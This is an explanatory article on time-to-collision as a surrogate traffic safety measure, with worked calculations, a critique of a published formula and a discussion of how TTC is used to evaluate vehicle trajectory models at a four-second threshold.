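# Time-to-collision as a safety measure for vehicle trajectory models, and the four-second threshold

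## Why traffic safety is measured without waiting for crashes

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and path. If they are not on a collision course, the value is infinite. Traffic engineers have used TTC since the early 1970s to find dangerous encounters between vehicles, and *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts* (Johnsson and Laureshyn, 2022) calls it the most frequently used indicator of its kind. It is now also used to test machine-learning models that predict or generate vehicle movements. In *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics*, Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) ran two such models at a simulated city intersection and counted every encounter with a TTC under four seconds as a concern.

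### Crash records

Road safety is usually defined in terms of crashes. *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, a report by Gettman and Head for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), defines the safety of a junction or road as the number of crashes, by type, expected there per unit of time. This expected number is a long-run average, and a single year's count estimates it only roughly. Oppe (1977), in *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique*, cites a study of 240 intersections in which accident counts from one year only moderately predicted those from another, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

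The main reason is that crashes are rare. Svensson (1998), in *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective*, reproduces estimates from US and Finnish data of how often an average driver meets various events, assuming a speed of 60 km/h and 20,000 km of driving a year:

| Event | Happens about once in | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| Driver error | 2 minutes | 2 km |
| Risky situation | 2 hours | 120 km |
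| Near-accident | 1 month | 2,000 km |
| Accident | 7.5 years | 150,000 km |
| Injury accident | 100 years | 2,000,000 km |
| Fatal accident | 2,000 years | 40,000,000 km |

Thousands of drivers pass through a junction, so crashes add up faster there than they do for any one driver, but still slowly. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong note in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that a usable estimate may take several years of observation, even for collisions between vehicles at busy urban intersections. The traffic flow or the road itself often changes in that time, so the record mixes crashes that happened under different conditions. Waiting also raises an ethical objection, since people get hurt while the evidence builds up.

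The records are also incomplete, because the police do not hear of every accident. According to Svensson, police statistics heavily underrepresent pedestrians and cyclists compared with hospital records. The police records also contain little about what the road users were doing just before the impact, which an engineer would need to know to change the layout. A report from the US National Academies lists timeliness, completeness and accuracy among the well-known limitations of collision databases.

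Anything new has no crash record. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview* makes this point about road designs that nobody has built and signal plans that nobody has tried in the field. A trajectory model that has only run on a computer has no crash record either.

### Conflicts and encounters

A surrogate safety measure is a quantity taken from ordinary traffic that stands in for crash records. Svensson says it should be based on events that are much more frequent than accidents, observable in traffic, and almost accidents themselves. She also wants a clear causal link between these events and accidents, because a statistical correlation alone could come from something else, such as the amount of traffic.

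A traffic conflict is an encounter that would end in a crash unless someone braked, steered or accelerated. The idea was around for many years before anyone applied it systematically, which SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, dates to the late 1960s. The first known technique came from General Motors, where Perkins and Harris wanted to find out in 1968 whether the company's cars performed differently from other makes at intersections. Their observers relied mainly on brake lights, which made conflicts easy to count but defined them very broadly, since drivers also brake as a precaution before a junction. Oppe argued that many of their cases were mere encounters, or just vehicles near each other.

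In 1977 researchers from several countries met in Oslo and agreed to define a traffic conflict as a situation in which road users have come so close in space and time that they are about to collide "if their movements remain unchanged". Davis and colleagues point out that the working definitions of a conflict all have a counterfactual part like this one, describing a crash that did not happen but would have happened had things been different. An observer at the roadside has to judge by eye whether the road users would have collided, but with TTC this can be calculated.

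An encounter is one continuous interaction between two vehicles, whether or not it is dangerous. If a car closes in on another that is slowing to turn, then drops back, that is one encounter, however many times a camera or computer samples it. Most encounters are harmless. Johnsson and Laureshyn studied motor vehicles turning right across the path of cyclists. At a signalised intersection in Spain, they found 417 encounters between a motor vehicle and a cyclist in 24 hours. About six weeks of video from the same site yielded 142 conflicts, some of them collisions, which is roughly three a day under a deliberately loose definition.

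Conflicts are far more common than crashes, though the ratio depends on the place and the definition. Svensson cites Swedish work in which serious conflicts were 1,000 to 30,000 times as frequent as injury accidents reported to the police. Lightburn (1984), in *The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, found 275 conflicts per accident at urban T-junctions, but only 125 for vehicles turning right out of the minor road. He also quotes an earlier figure of 2,000 for intersections on rural dual carriageways. Because these ratios vary so widely, a conflict count from one site cannot simply be used to forecast crashes at another, but it does give engineers data to analyse after days of observation.

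### From ordinary passages to crashes

This approach assumes that traffic events form a scale of severity, which the Swedish researcher Christer Hydén drew as a pyramid in 1987. The base consists of undisturbed passages, in which road users pass independently of each other. The next level is potential conflicts, in which two road users must cross paths and adjust early and smoothly. In a slight conflict, they are on a collision course but someone acts in good time. In a serious conflict, the evasive action starts late, and the event could easily have been an accident. Accidents form the tip. The pyramid resembles Heinrich's Triangle, an older hypothesis about industrial accidents, which holds that events become rarer as they become more severe.

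Svensson tested the pyramid shape by recording interactions between drivers and pedestrians at three intersections, two with signals and one without. She included only pairs on a collision course and graded each by speed and by the time left when someone began to brake or swerve. The counts bulged in the middle and thinned out towards both the mild and severe ends, instead of forming a pyramid. At the intersection without signals, drivers going straight ahead produced a narrow bulge at fairly high severities. At the intersections with signals, the bulge was wider and at lower severities. She suspected that the first pattern protects against the worst events, because frequent moderately serious interactions keep road users alert. Her results suggested a border on the severity scale, above which many interactions are a sign of danger and below which they are a sign of safety. Three intersections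 are a small basis for a general rule, but if she is right, the meaning of a total count depends heavily on the lowest severity included.

Some researchers reject the idea that conflicts and crashes belong on a single scale. They argue that a conflict cannot lead to a collision, because an event is only called a conflict if no collision happened. Conflicts and crashes would then be alternative outcomes of the same kind of situation. Johnsson and Laureshyn apply this argument to the lowest TTC of an encounter. If the lowest value was one second, it never reached zero, so there was no collision. They write that the foundation for using such events to predict crashes "appears to be quite shaky".

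Svensson replies that nobody should infer anything from one conflict. She argues that a large set of similar conflicts at one site, each slightly different, shows what kinds of collision could occur if circumstances were a bit less favourable. She also points to Hydén's data, in which accidents and conflicts overlapped when he plotted them by speed and remaining time. This is a fair reply, but Hydén took both values at the moment when evasive action began. The overlap therefore supports a scale built on that moment more strongly than one built on the lowest TTC, which usually comes later.

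### Hayward's danger scale

J. C. Hayward introduced time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would collide, in a 1971 thesis on near misses at urban intersections, and presented it to the US Highway Research Board the following January. *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed a danger scale for traffic events, with time-to-collision as its unit, so that researchers could detect near misses objectively.

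Swedish researchers had been using distance instead of time, and classed a conflict as serious if the road users came within a metre of each other. Hayward objected that the danger also depends on their speeds and the angle between their paths. If two cars are ten metres apart, they have an ample ten seconds when the gap shrinks by one metre a second, but only one second when it shrinks by ten metres a second. Swedish researchers later switched to a time criterion too.

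Hayward used a video recorder with a loop of tape, linked to a film camera that could save the last twenty seconds on command. An observer could therefore see an encounter happen and still capture the approach to it. TTC falls as the vehicles near each other and rises again once a driver brakes or steers away. Hayward used the minimum TTC to measure how close the encounter had come to a collision. According to Oppe, he reserved the term "near miss" for events less than half a second from collision, a limit Oppe called fairly arbitrary. Hayward also estimated that a site has as many conflicts in a day as accidents in a year. Perkins and Harris, who used brake lights to identify conflicts, had estimated that a site has as many conflicts in an hour as accidents in a year.

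TTC spread largely because it is convenient. It needs only the vehicles' positions, speeds and outlines, and it is measured in seconds, which anyone can compare with a driver's reaction time. It also removes the need for trained roadside observers, who are expensive and not always reliable. When researchers compared eight conflict techniques in Malmö in 1983, the Swedish observers estimated the remaining time with an average error of only 0.05 seconds, but they missed about 26% of the conflicts they should have scored.

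TTC can be computed from position data from different sources, including video, radar and simulation. In *Large-Scale Automated Analysis of Vehicle Interactions and Collisions*, Saunier, Sayed and Ismail used software to track road users in video recordings from Kentucky containing more than 300 severe interactions and collisions, and computed a version of TTC at each instant. A car's radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing, which is enough for a collision warning. FHWA's conflict software, first released in 2008, reads simulation files that record each vehicle's location and dimensions about every tenth of a second.

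Automation is also why nearly everyone uses the minimum TTC. The Swedish technique instead uses the TTC when a road user starts to brake or swerve, which Johnsson and Laureshyn think is better justified in theory. But to find that value, a computer must first work out when the evasive action began, whereas it can find the minimum by picking the lowest number from a list. Johnsson and Laureshyn call the reasons for using the minimum "purely pragmatic".

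### Trajectory models and microsimulators

A trajectory is a road user's position recorded over time, usually at regular intervals. A trajectory model is a program that learns from many such records how road users move, then produces future positions for new ones. The models that Ranjan and colleagues tested use a vehicle's recent positions, speeds and accelerations, its neighbours' movements and the state of the traffic signal to produce a probability distribution over where the vehicle will be next. Most work on such models is for self-driving cars, where the model uses one car's sensor data to predict what the road users around it will do, so that the car can plan its path. Traffic authorities want to generate the movements of all the vehicles at an intersection at once, seen from above, to study how well and how safely it would work under traffic that nobody has recorded.

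Engineers have long done this second job with a traffic microsimulator, a program that simulates traffic one vehicle at a time. At each small step of simulated time, it updates every vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and lane in response to the signals, the road layout and the other vehicles. In place of a driver, written rules determine how closely a vehicle follows the one ahead, when it changes lane, and how large an opening in crossing traffic it will accept. Gettman and Head stress that the programmers assumed safe drivers. Some simulated drivers are more aggressive than others, but none makes the mistakes that cause real crashes. The simulators that Gettman and Head reviewed therefore produced no crashes to count, so near misses were the only safety evidence available.

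Ranjan and colleagues trained their models on traffic from SUMO, a widely used microsimulator, and then let the models' output move the vehicles inside it. When a learned model controls the vehicles, the simulator's built-in safety rules no longer guarantee safe behaviour, so low TTC values may come from the model's mistakes. They may also come from ordinary queuing and turning, which bring even careful human drivers close together. An engineer therefore can't tell from a TTC below four seconds alone whether the model made a mistake.

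## Computing time-to-collision from distance and speed

### One vehicle following another

The simplest case is a car following another in the same lane. TTC is then the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

The gap is the distance between the nearest points of the two vehicles, here the follower's front bumper and the leader's rear bumper. The closing speed is the rate at which the gap shrinks. Suppose the follower drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the leader drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the gap is 20 m. The gap shrinks by 5 m every second, so the TTC is 20 / 5 = 4.0 seconds. One second later, the gap is 15 m and the TTC is 3.0 seconds. TTC falls by one second per second as long as both vehicles hold their speeds.

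The formula is valid only while the follower is faster. Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, derive it by writing each car's position as its starting point plus speed times time, setting the gap to zero and solving for time. If the leader is faster, the solution is negative, which puts the contact in the past. Li and colleagues take this to mean there is no risk of collision. *Video-based Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Analysis During Football Games* (2024) treats negative values the same way for vehicles moving along one line. By definition, the TTC for such a pair is infinite.

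Trajectory data usually give one point per vehicle, such as its centre, so the analyst has to subtract the parts of the vehicles that lie between the two points. For example, two cars that are each 5 m long, with a gap of 20 m, have their centres 25 m apart. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the correct TTC is 20 / 5 = 4.0 seconds, but the distance between centres gives 25 / 5 = 5.0 seconds. At the same closing speed, the centre-based value does not fall to four seconds until the gap is only 15 m and the true TTC is 3.0 seconds.

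This error equals the extra distance divided by the closing speed. For 5 m cars, it is half a second at a closing speed of 10 m/s and five seconds at 1 m/s. It is therefore largest in slow traffic, such as a queue at a signal, and it grows with vehicle length. *Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* (2022) plots the minimum TTC of its conflicts calculated first from centre points and then from vehicle outlines.

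### Vehicles that cross, turn or meet

At an intersection, many pairs of vehicles have no leader and no follower. The general definition covers them too: TTC is the earliest time at which the two vehicles' footprints would touch if each moved forward at its present velocity. A footprint is the area of road that a vehicle covers, usually drawn as a rectangle called a bounding box. Velocity means speed together with direction. Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)*, an entry in an online catalogue of danger measures for automated driving, gives a formal version, which in slightly simpler notation is:

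TTC = min( { t ≥ 0 : d(p₁(t), p₂(t)) = 0 } ∪ { ∞ } )

In this expression, p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the predicted positions of the two vehicles t seconds from now, and d is the distance between them. Time-to-collision is the earliest future time at which that distance is zero. The formula includes infinity in the set of times so that the result is infinite if the vehicles never touch. The car-following formula is the special case in which both vehicles move along the same line.

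For an example, take two cars approaching a right-angle crossing. Each drives at 10 m/s, and the centre of each is 30 m from the point where their paths cross. Car A is heading east and car B is heading north. With the crossing point as the origin, A is at (−30, 0) and B is at (0, −30). The computation has four steps:

1. **Relative position.** Subtract B's position from A's, which gives (−30, 30). A is 30 m west and 30 m north of B, or 42.4 m away in a straight line.
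2. **Relative velocity.** Subtract B's velocity from A's, which gives (10, −10). Seen from B, A is moving south-east at 14.1 m/s.
3. **Footprint overlap.** Hold B still, slide A's footprint along the relative velocity, and check whether it would run into B's. In this case A is heading straight for B.
4. **First contact.** Divide the distance that A's footprint can slide before it touches B's by the relative speed. If the cars were points, this would be 42.4 / 14.1 = 3.0 seconds.

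*Analysis of lane-change conflict between cars and trucks at merging section* (2022) also holds one vehicle still and moves the other at the relative velocity. This leaves only one moving object to follow, without changing whether or when the vehicles touch. In *Varying critical time to collision*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues also rotate the axes so that one points along the relative velocity. If the sideways offset between the vehicles is small enough for them to collide, the distance along that axis determines when.

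Cars have length and width, so they collide sooner than points would. If both cars in the example are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, their corners touch after about 2.7 seconds, when each centre is still 3.15 m from the crossing point.

The easiest footprint to compute with is a circle. Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration*, use circles for the constant-velocity version of TTC. Two circles touch when the distance between their centres equals the sum of their radii, R. If r is the relative position and u the relative velocity, the condition is |r + ut| = R. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in t, and its smaller solution is the moment of first contact:

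t = [ −r·u − √( (r·u)² − |u|² (|r|² − R²) ) ] / |u|²

The dot product r·u is negative when the vehicles are approaching each other and positive when they are separating, in which case the TTC is infinite. The TTC is also infinite if the expression under the square root is negative, because the circles will miss each other. The larger solution is the time at which the circles would stop overlapping if they could pass through each other. With circles 4 m across, the two cars in the example touch after 2.7 seconds, about the same as with rectangles. The drawback is that a circle covering a 4.5 m car from end to end is wider than an ordinary traffic lane, so the calculation can give a finite TTC for two oncoming cars that would pass safely in neighbouring lanes.

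Rectangles avoid this but require a longer calculation. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, used them to find conflicts in simulations of five signalised intersections in Leeds. At each time step, their procedure draws a line from every corner of one vehicle in the direction of the relative velocity and measures the distance to where it meets an edge of the other vehicle. It does the same from the other vehicle's corners and ignores any contact that lies behind the corner. The TTC is the shortest of these distances divided by the relative speed, or infinite if no line meets an edge. Checking the corners is enough because, as *Analysis of lane-change conflict between cars and trucks at merging section* points out, a contact always involves at least one vehicle's corner.

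The choice of footprint can determine whether the calculation finds a collision. Suppose car B starts 34 m from the crossing point instead of 30 m. Car A's centre gets there after 3.0 seconds and B's after 3.4 seconds, so if the cars are treated as points, they never meet and the TTC is infinite. If they are treated as rectangles, B's front hits A's side after about 3.1 seconds. If B starts 40 m away, A clears the crossing before B arrives, so the TTC is infinite for rectangles too, even though the two paths cross.

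In their review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) identify this as a general weakness of computing TTC with points. Two paths may cross at an intersection, but two points are very unlikely to reach the same place at exactly the same time, so the TTC is infinite in many scenes. They write that using shapes instead of points partly solves the problem, but they still advise against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections.

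Some methods treat the two directions separately. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) describes a version by Guo and colleagues that computes one time for contact lengthwise and another for contact sideways, then takes the smaller. A time counts only if the vehicles also overlap in the other direction at that moment. In the example of the crossing cars, when B starts 34 m away, the two rectangles begin to overlap in the east-west direction after 2.7 seconds, but this time doesn't count because B's front is still 4 m short of A's side. They begin to overlap in the north-south direction after 3.1 seconds, while A is still in front of B, so the cars collide then.

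The same calculation works for a pedestrian and a car. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (2026) uses their positions, headings, velocities and dimensions to check whether their bounding boxes would meet. It repeats this for several nearby vehicles at every time step and feeds the TTC values into the model that predicts where the pedestrian will go.

The meaning of a negative time-to-collision depends on the software. In the car-following formula, it means that the vehicles are separating, but in code published by Jiao (2022), it means that their bounding boxes already overlap. Because a bounding box is slightly larger than a car with rounded corners, cars whose boxes overlap are extremely close but have not necessarily touched. Discarding all negative values as harmless would therefore remove the closest encounters from results computed with this code.

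Li and colleagues compared the simple one-dimensional TTC formula with a three-dimensional version in simulation experiments. The one-dimensional result could be off by 300% for TTC values above 1.5 seconds, a range that includes the four-second threshold, compared with about 20% for values below 1.5 seconds. The three-dimensional version also models the vehicles' movement in more detail, so geometry may not account for the whole difference.

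### The formula printed by Ranjan and colleagues

In words, Ranjan and colleagues define TTC in the usual way, but the equation in their paper is much narrower:

TTC = d / |v₁ − v₂|

They define d as the distance between the two vehicles and v₁ and v₂ as their speeds, but do not specify whether d runs between the vehicles' centres or their nearest points. If d is the distance between the nearest points, the equation gives the right answer for a faster car behind a slower one in the same lane. It fails in other situations because speed has no direction and the absolute value does not show whether the vehicles are approaching or separating.

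The two cars at the right-angle crossing both drive at 10 m/s. The difference between their speeds is zero, so the printed formula gives an infinite TTC, although the cars, treated as points, would meet in 3.0 seconds. The opposite error occurs when a leader at 15 m/s pulls away from a follower at 10 m/s across a gap of 15 m. The formula gives 15 / 5 = 3 seconds, which would count as a concern under a four-second threshold, but the gap is growing by 5 m every second, so the cars are not going to collide. The formula also overestimates TTC for head-on approaches. Two cars 50 m apart, approaching head-on at 15 m/s and 10 m/s, close at 25 m/s and would collide in 2.0 seconds, but the formula gives 10.

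| Situation | Printed formula | General definition |
|---|---|---|
| Follower at 15 m/s, leader at 10 m/s, gap 20 m | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Two cars at 10 m/s, each 30 m from a right-angle crossing point | infinite | 3.0 s (as points) |
| Leader at 15 m/s, follower at 10 m/s, gap 15 m | 3.0 s | infinite |
| Head-on at 15 m/s and 10 m/s, gap 50 m | 10.0 s | 2.0 s |

Replacing the speeds with velocities would fix part of this. The crossing cars would then have a relative speed of 14.1 m/s and a correct TTC of 3.0 seconds, and the head-on pair would correctly get 2.0 seconds. But the leader pulling away would still get 3 seconds, because the absolute value removes the sign. Two oncoming cars in neighbouring lanes would also get a short TTC, although they would pass each other safely. A correct formula must account for whether the vehicles are approaching each other and whether their footprints would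 overlap.

Code from the simulation software company Ansys also subtracts one speed from another, but it makes the distance negative when the other vehicle is behind. On a straight road with traffic in one direction, the sign is enough to distinguish a car that is catching up from one that is falling back. The sign does not help with the crossing cars, because the difference between their speeds is still zero.

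Ranjan and colleagues took their TTC values from SUMO's built-in module rather than the printed equation, so the errors in the table do not affect their results. Someone who repeated the study by programming the equation as printed would miss some crossing encounters and count some harmless ones. Incomplete definitions are an old problem in driving research. In *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*, Green complains that researchers often fail to define their measures consistently, and lists two open questions for TTC: whether the calculation includes acceleration, and what it assumes about changes of path.

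### Equal speeds and time headway

By definition, TTC assumes that neither car brakes, so it can be infinite even when two cars are dangerously close. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a gap of 10 m. The closing speed is zero, so the TTC is infinite. If the follower is faster by 0.1 m/s, the TTC is 100 seconds, still far above any threshold in use. Yet the follower would cover the 10 m in a third of a second, so its driver would have hardly any time to react if the leader braked.

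Time headway covers this case. It is the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point, normally measured from front bumper to front bumper. If the leader in the example is 5 m long, the two fronts are 15 m apart and the time headway is 15 / 30 = 0.5 seconds. The calculation uses the follower's speed but not the leader's, so the headway is short whether or not the gap is shrinking.

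Green warns that researchers use "headway" in two ways. Highway engineers measure from front to front to find how many vehicles a lane can carry. Researchers who study drivers often measure from the back of the leading vehicle to the front of the following one, which is more properly called a time gap. In Green's example, a driver follows at 96 km/h with a time gap of 1.0 seconds, or 26.8 m. If the leading vehicle is 4.7 m long, the front-to-front headway is 1.17 seconds. Behind an 18.3 m tractor-trailer, it would be about 1.7 seconds, although the driver has the same room to react.

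Headway and TTC can rank the same situations in opposite orders. The follower at 15 m/s who is 20 m behind a leader at 10 m/s has a TTC of 4.0 seconds and a time gap of 1.3 seconds. The tailgater at 30 m/s has an infinite TTC and a time gap of 0.33 seconds, and so is in less danger than the first driver by TTC but in more danger by time gap. Vogel (2003), in *A comparison of headway and time to collision as safety indicators*, concluded that the two measures are independent. Neither can replace the other, because a low TTC means that the vehicles will soon collide if they keep their present speeds, while a short headway means that the follower has little room if those speeds change.

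Whether TTC or the time gap is more useful may depend on speed. *The Relationship between Different Safety Indicators in Car-following Situations* compared the two in real driving data from China. It found the time gap more appropriate at high speeds and recommends using both at low speeds. Traffic near a signal mostly moves at low speeds. But the time gap only makes sense for vehicles that follow one another, so it cannot replace TTC where paths cross.

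### Inverse TTC

Some researchers use inverse TTC, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. A higher value means more danger. A TTC of four seconds becomes 0.25 per second, and a TTC of two seconds becomes 0.5 per second.

The main advantage of inverse TTC is that it has no jump at equal speeds. Suppose the gap is 20 m and the closing speed falls from 0.1 m/s through zero to −0.1 m/s, a change that no driver would notice. The TTC given by the car-following formula goes from 200 seconds to infinity and then to −200 seconds, while inverse TTC goes from 0.005 to 0 to −0.005 per second. Inverse TTC can therefore describe a whole encounter as one smooth curve, positive while the vehicles approach and negative while they separate.

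Inverse TTC is also easier to average. If one pair of vehicles has a TTC of four seconds and another has an infinite TTC, the average TTC is infinite, whatever the first pair's value. The average of their inverse values is 0.125 per second. Either form gives the same count of approaching pairs below a threshold, since a TTC under four seconds is equivalent to an inverse TTC above 0.25 per second. The inverse form doesn't help with tailgating, because two cars at equal speeds have an inverse TTC of zero however close together they are.

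### Measurement error

TTC is distance divided by closing speed, so a small error in measured speed can change TTC a great deal when the closing speed is low. In each row of the table below, the true TTC is 4.0 seconds, and the measured closing speed may be wrong by 0.5 m/s in either direction.

| Closing speed | Gap | Range of computed TTC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 40 m | 3.8 to 4.2 s |
| 5 m/s | 20 m | 3.6 to 4.4 s |
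| 2 m/s | 8 m | 3.2 to 5.3 s |
| 1 m/s | 4 m | 2.7 to 8.0 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 m | 2.0 s to infinite |

The bottom rows are typical of cars approaching the back of a queue. At those closing speeds, the error alone can put a pair's computed time-to-collision well below the four-second threshold or far above it.

An error of 0.5 m/s is easy to make with video. A camera records positions, and software calculates speeds from the change between frames. At ten frames a second, a false shift of 10 cm from one frame to the next adds a false speed of 1 m/s. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in data from a fish-eye camera at an intersection beside the University of Florida. The boxes that the software drew around vehicles jittered, mainly sideways, which produced artificially large velocities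 and accelerations. The effect was worst on curves, where it is hard to tell a false sideways shift from a real turn.

They fitted a smooth curve to each vehicle's path and moved the recorded positions onto it. The median change in heading between frames fell from 0.0175 radians, about one degree, to 0.0006, but the largest 5% of heading changes did not improve. Heading errors matter in two dimensions because the calculation projects each vehicle forward in a straight line. Over 40 m, an error of one degree moves the predicted position sideways by 0.7 m, which can turn a near miss into a predicted collision or the reverse.

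Using the minimum TTC makes the problem worse. A three-second encounter recorded at ten frames a second has 30 TTC values. An error that lowers one of them is likely to affect the minimum, and errors that raise others usually don't offset it. Noisy data therefore tend to make encounters look more dangerous than they were, unless the analyst smooths the speeds first or requires the TTC to stay low for several frames in a row.

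A simulator has no camera, so its positions and speeds contain no measurement error of this kind, but a trajectory model can introduce similar jitter. If the model produces a position every tenth of a second and the speed comes from the difference between successive positions, jitter of a few centimetres changes the TTC just as a shaking bounding box does.

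## What happens when vehicles do not keep their speed and path

Every TTC value depends on a forecast, usually that both vehicles will keep their speed and direction. This constant-velocity assumption requires no guess about the drivers' intentions, and it matches the definition of a traffic conflict, which is also based on unchanged movements. But drivers often brake and steer, especially at intersections.

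Take again the follower at 15 m/s who is 20 m behind a leader at 10 m/s, with a TTC of 4.0 seconds. If the leader now brakes at 3 m/s² and the follower does not react, the gap shrinks by 5t metres because of the present difference in speed, and by another 1.5t² metres because of the braking. Together these reach 20 m after about 2.35 seconds. Other reactions give other results for the same two cars:

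| What the drivers do from now on | Time to contact |
|---|---|
| Both keep their speeds | 4.0 s |
| Leader brakes at 3 m/s², follower keeps its speed | 2.35 s |
| Leader brakes at 8 m/s², follower accelerates at 3 m/s² | 1.5 s |
| Leader keeps its speed, follower brakes at 3 m/s² | never |
| Both brake at 8 m/s² | never |

The constant-velocity forecast becomes less accurate further into the future. *Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* measured its error using an hour of drone video of 4,871 vehicles at a large signalised intersection in Orlando, Florida. The researchers excluded stationary vehicles, projected the others forward at constant velocity, and compared the results with the recorded positions. The average error was 0.5 m after one second and 3.2 m, nearly twice the width of a car, after three seconds. A TTC just under four seconds depends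 on an even longer forecast.

### Constant acceleration

The simplest change is to assume that both vehicles keep their present acceleration instead of their present speed. Ozbay, Yang and colleagues, in *Derivation and Validation of New Simulation-Based Surrogate Safety Measure* (2008), proposed a measure of this kind, now known as modified TTC. If c is the closing speed and a is the follower's acceleration minus the leader's, contact occurs when

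gap = c·t + ½·a·t²

and the solution is

t = [ −c + √(c² + 2·a·gap) ] / a

In the example, c is 5 m/s and a is 0 − (−3) = 3 m/s², which gives (−5 + 12.04) / 3 = 2.35 seconds. If a is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the ordinary TTC applies. If there is no positive solution, the vehicles never touch and the value is infinite.

Modified TTC also gives a finite value for some tailgaters. For the two cars travelling 10 m apart at 30 m/s, it is 2.6 seconds if the leader is braking at 3 m/s². It still gives no warning before the leader brakes.

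A related measure, potential TTC, assumes that the leader keeps braking while the follower holds a constant speed, as in the worked example. Criticality Metrics' *PTTC (Potential Time To Collision)* rates it as highly sensitive for car-following because this assumption is close to the worst case for the follower. For the same reason, it can flag too many harmless situations.

Both formulas can give the wrong time near a queue, because they allow a braking car to stop and then reverse. Suppose a leader at 3 m/s brakes at 3 m/s², and a follower is 20 m behind at 5 m/s. The leader stops after one second, and the follower would reach it after 4.3 seconds. The formula gives 3.0 seconds, because it has the leader rolling backwards for the last two. The analyst has to check when each vehicle would stop and set its speed to zero from then on.

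Acceleration is also harder to measure than speed. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* calculated it from changes in speed and smoothed out the noise, which delayed the signal by about 0.25 seconds. The paper simulated 30 crashes in which a lorry cut in front of a car. Its new measures identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, compared with seven for an older two-dimensional TTC. One new measure assumed constant speed and the other constant acceleration, but they gave nearly identical results in the one sideswipe examined in detail, so the improvement seems to come mainly from better geometry. The simulated vehicles also accelerated at a constant rate, which suited the constant-acceleration measure better than real traffic would.

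In real traffic, assuming constant acceleration can give a worse forecast than assuming constant velocity. Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026), in *PRISA*, describe a system that monitors intersections with roadside laser scanners. At a signalised intersection in Chattanooga, Tennessee, they compared forecasts with the positions vehicles and pedestrians reached 2.4 seconds later. The average error was 3.6 m for constant velocity and 11.3 m for constant acceleration, and two other intersections gave similar results. Drivers rarely hold a constant acceleration for long, and an error of 1 m/s² in acceleration shifts the predicted position by 2.9 m over 2.4 seconds.

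The choice between the two assumptions changes which moments look dangerous. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 safety measures on car-following data by checking whether pairs of measures agreed on which of two recorded moments was riskier. TTC and modified TTC differ in a single assumption, yet their agreement score was only 0.67, where 1 means complete agreement.

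### Worst-case motion

Worst time-to-collision, one of the measures that Westhofen and colleagues review, is the earliest time at which two vehicles could collide if each could take any physically possible path, however unlikely. This corresponds roughly to the case in the table above where the leader brakes hard while the follower accelerates. The measure is very cautious because it is calculated as though both drivers were in effect trying to crash.

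The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM) assumes that only one of them is. Weng, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, designed it for testing self-driving cars. The other road user does whatever is most likely to cause a collision, and the car under test does whatever is most likely to prevent it. For each moment t in the near future, the method calculates

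h(t) = min over the other's actions, max over the test car's actions, of the distance between them at t

The calculation proceeds as follows:

1. **Start with one other road user.** Look 0.1 seconds ahead and calculate h.
2. **Check for a collision.** If h is 2 m or less, the test car cannot be sure of escaping, and the time is recorded.
3. **Look further ahead.** Otherwise, repeat the calculation in steps of 0.1 seconds, up to one second.
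4. **Repeat for everyone nearby.** The result is the shortest time found for any road user, or one second if the test car can always escape.

Weng and colleagues limited the possible actions to what vehicles can physically do, and based the acceleration limits on tests of six vehicles, three of them electric. They also assumed that at most one road user at a time is hostile and that the rest cooperate. Without this assumption, a car in the middle of a group on a motorway would nearly always count as unsafe, because the cars around it could box it in.

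In a SUMO simulation, two automated drivers, one set to drive more aggressively, each drove for 12,000 seconds without a collision. By the metric, the aggressive driver was in an unsafe state for 112 seconds and the other for 96, a difference that a count of crashes would not show.

MPrISM results cannot be compared with a four-second TTC threshold, because the highest value in this version, one second, means "safe". The equations also assume small changes in speed and heading, which suits a lane change better than a sharp turn at an intersection. As Singh and colleagues stress, any guarantee from such a measure holds only as long as its assumptions do. If two drivers make dangerous moves at once, a car that MPrISM classed as safe may be unable to avoid a collision.

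### Turning and crossing traffic

At an intersection, a forecast must be accurate about direction as well as speed. Suppose a car is turning left at 5 m/s along a curve with a radius of 10 m, and it momentarily points straight at a car waiting 15 m away. The straight-line forecast gives a TTC of 3.0 seconds, which is under the four-second threshold. But the turning car's heading changes by about 29 degrees a second, so it will not reach the waiting car.

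The opposite error occurs when two cars approach each other in neighbouring lanes and one is about to turn left across the other's path. While both drive straight, the TTC is infinite because the forecast has them passing safely. Once the turn begins, the front corner of the turning car can be in the other car's way in about a second, so the TTC becomes low only when there is little time left.

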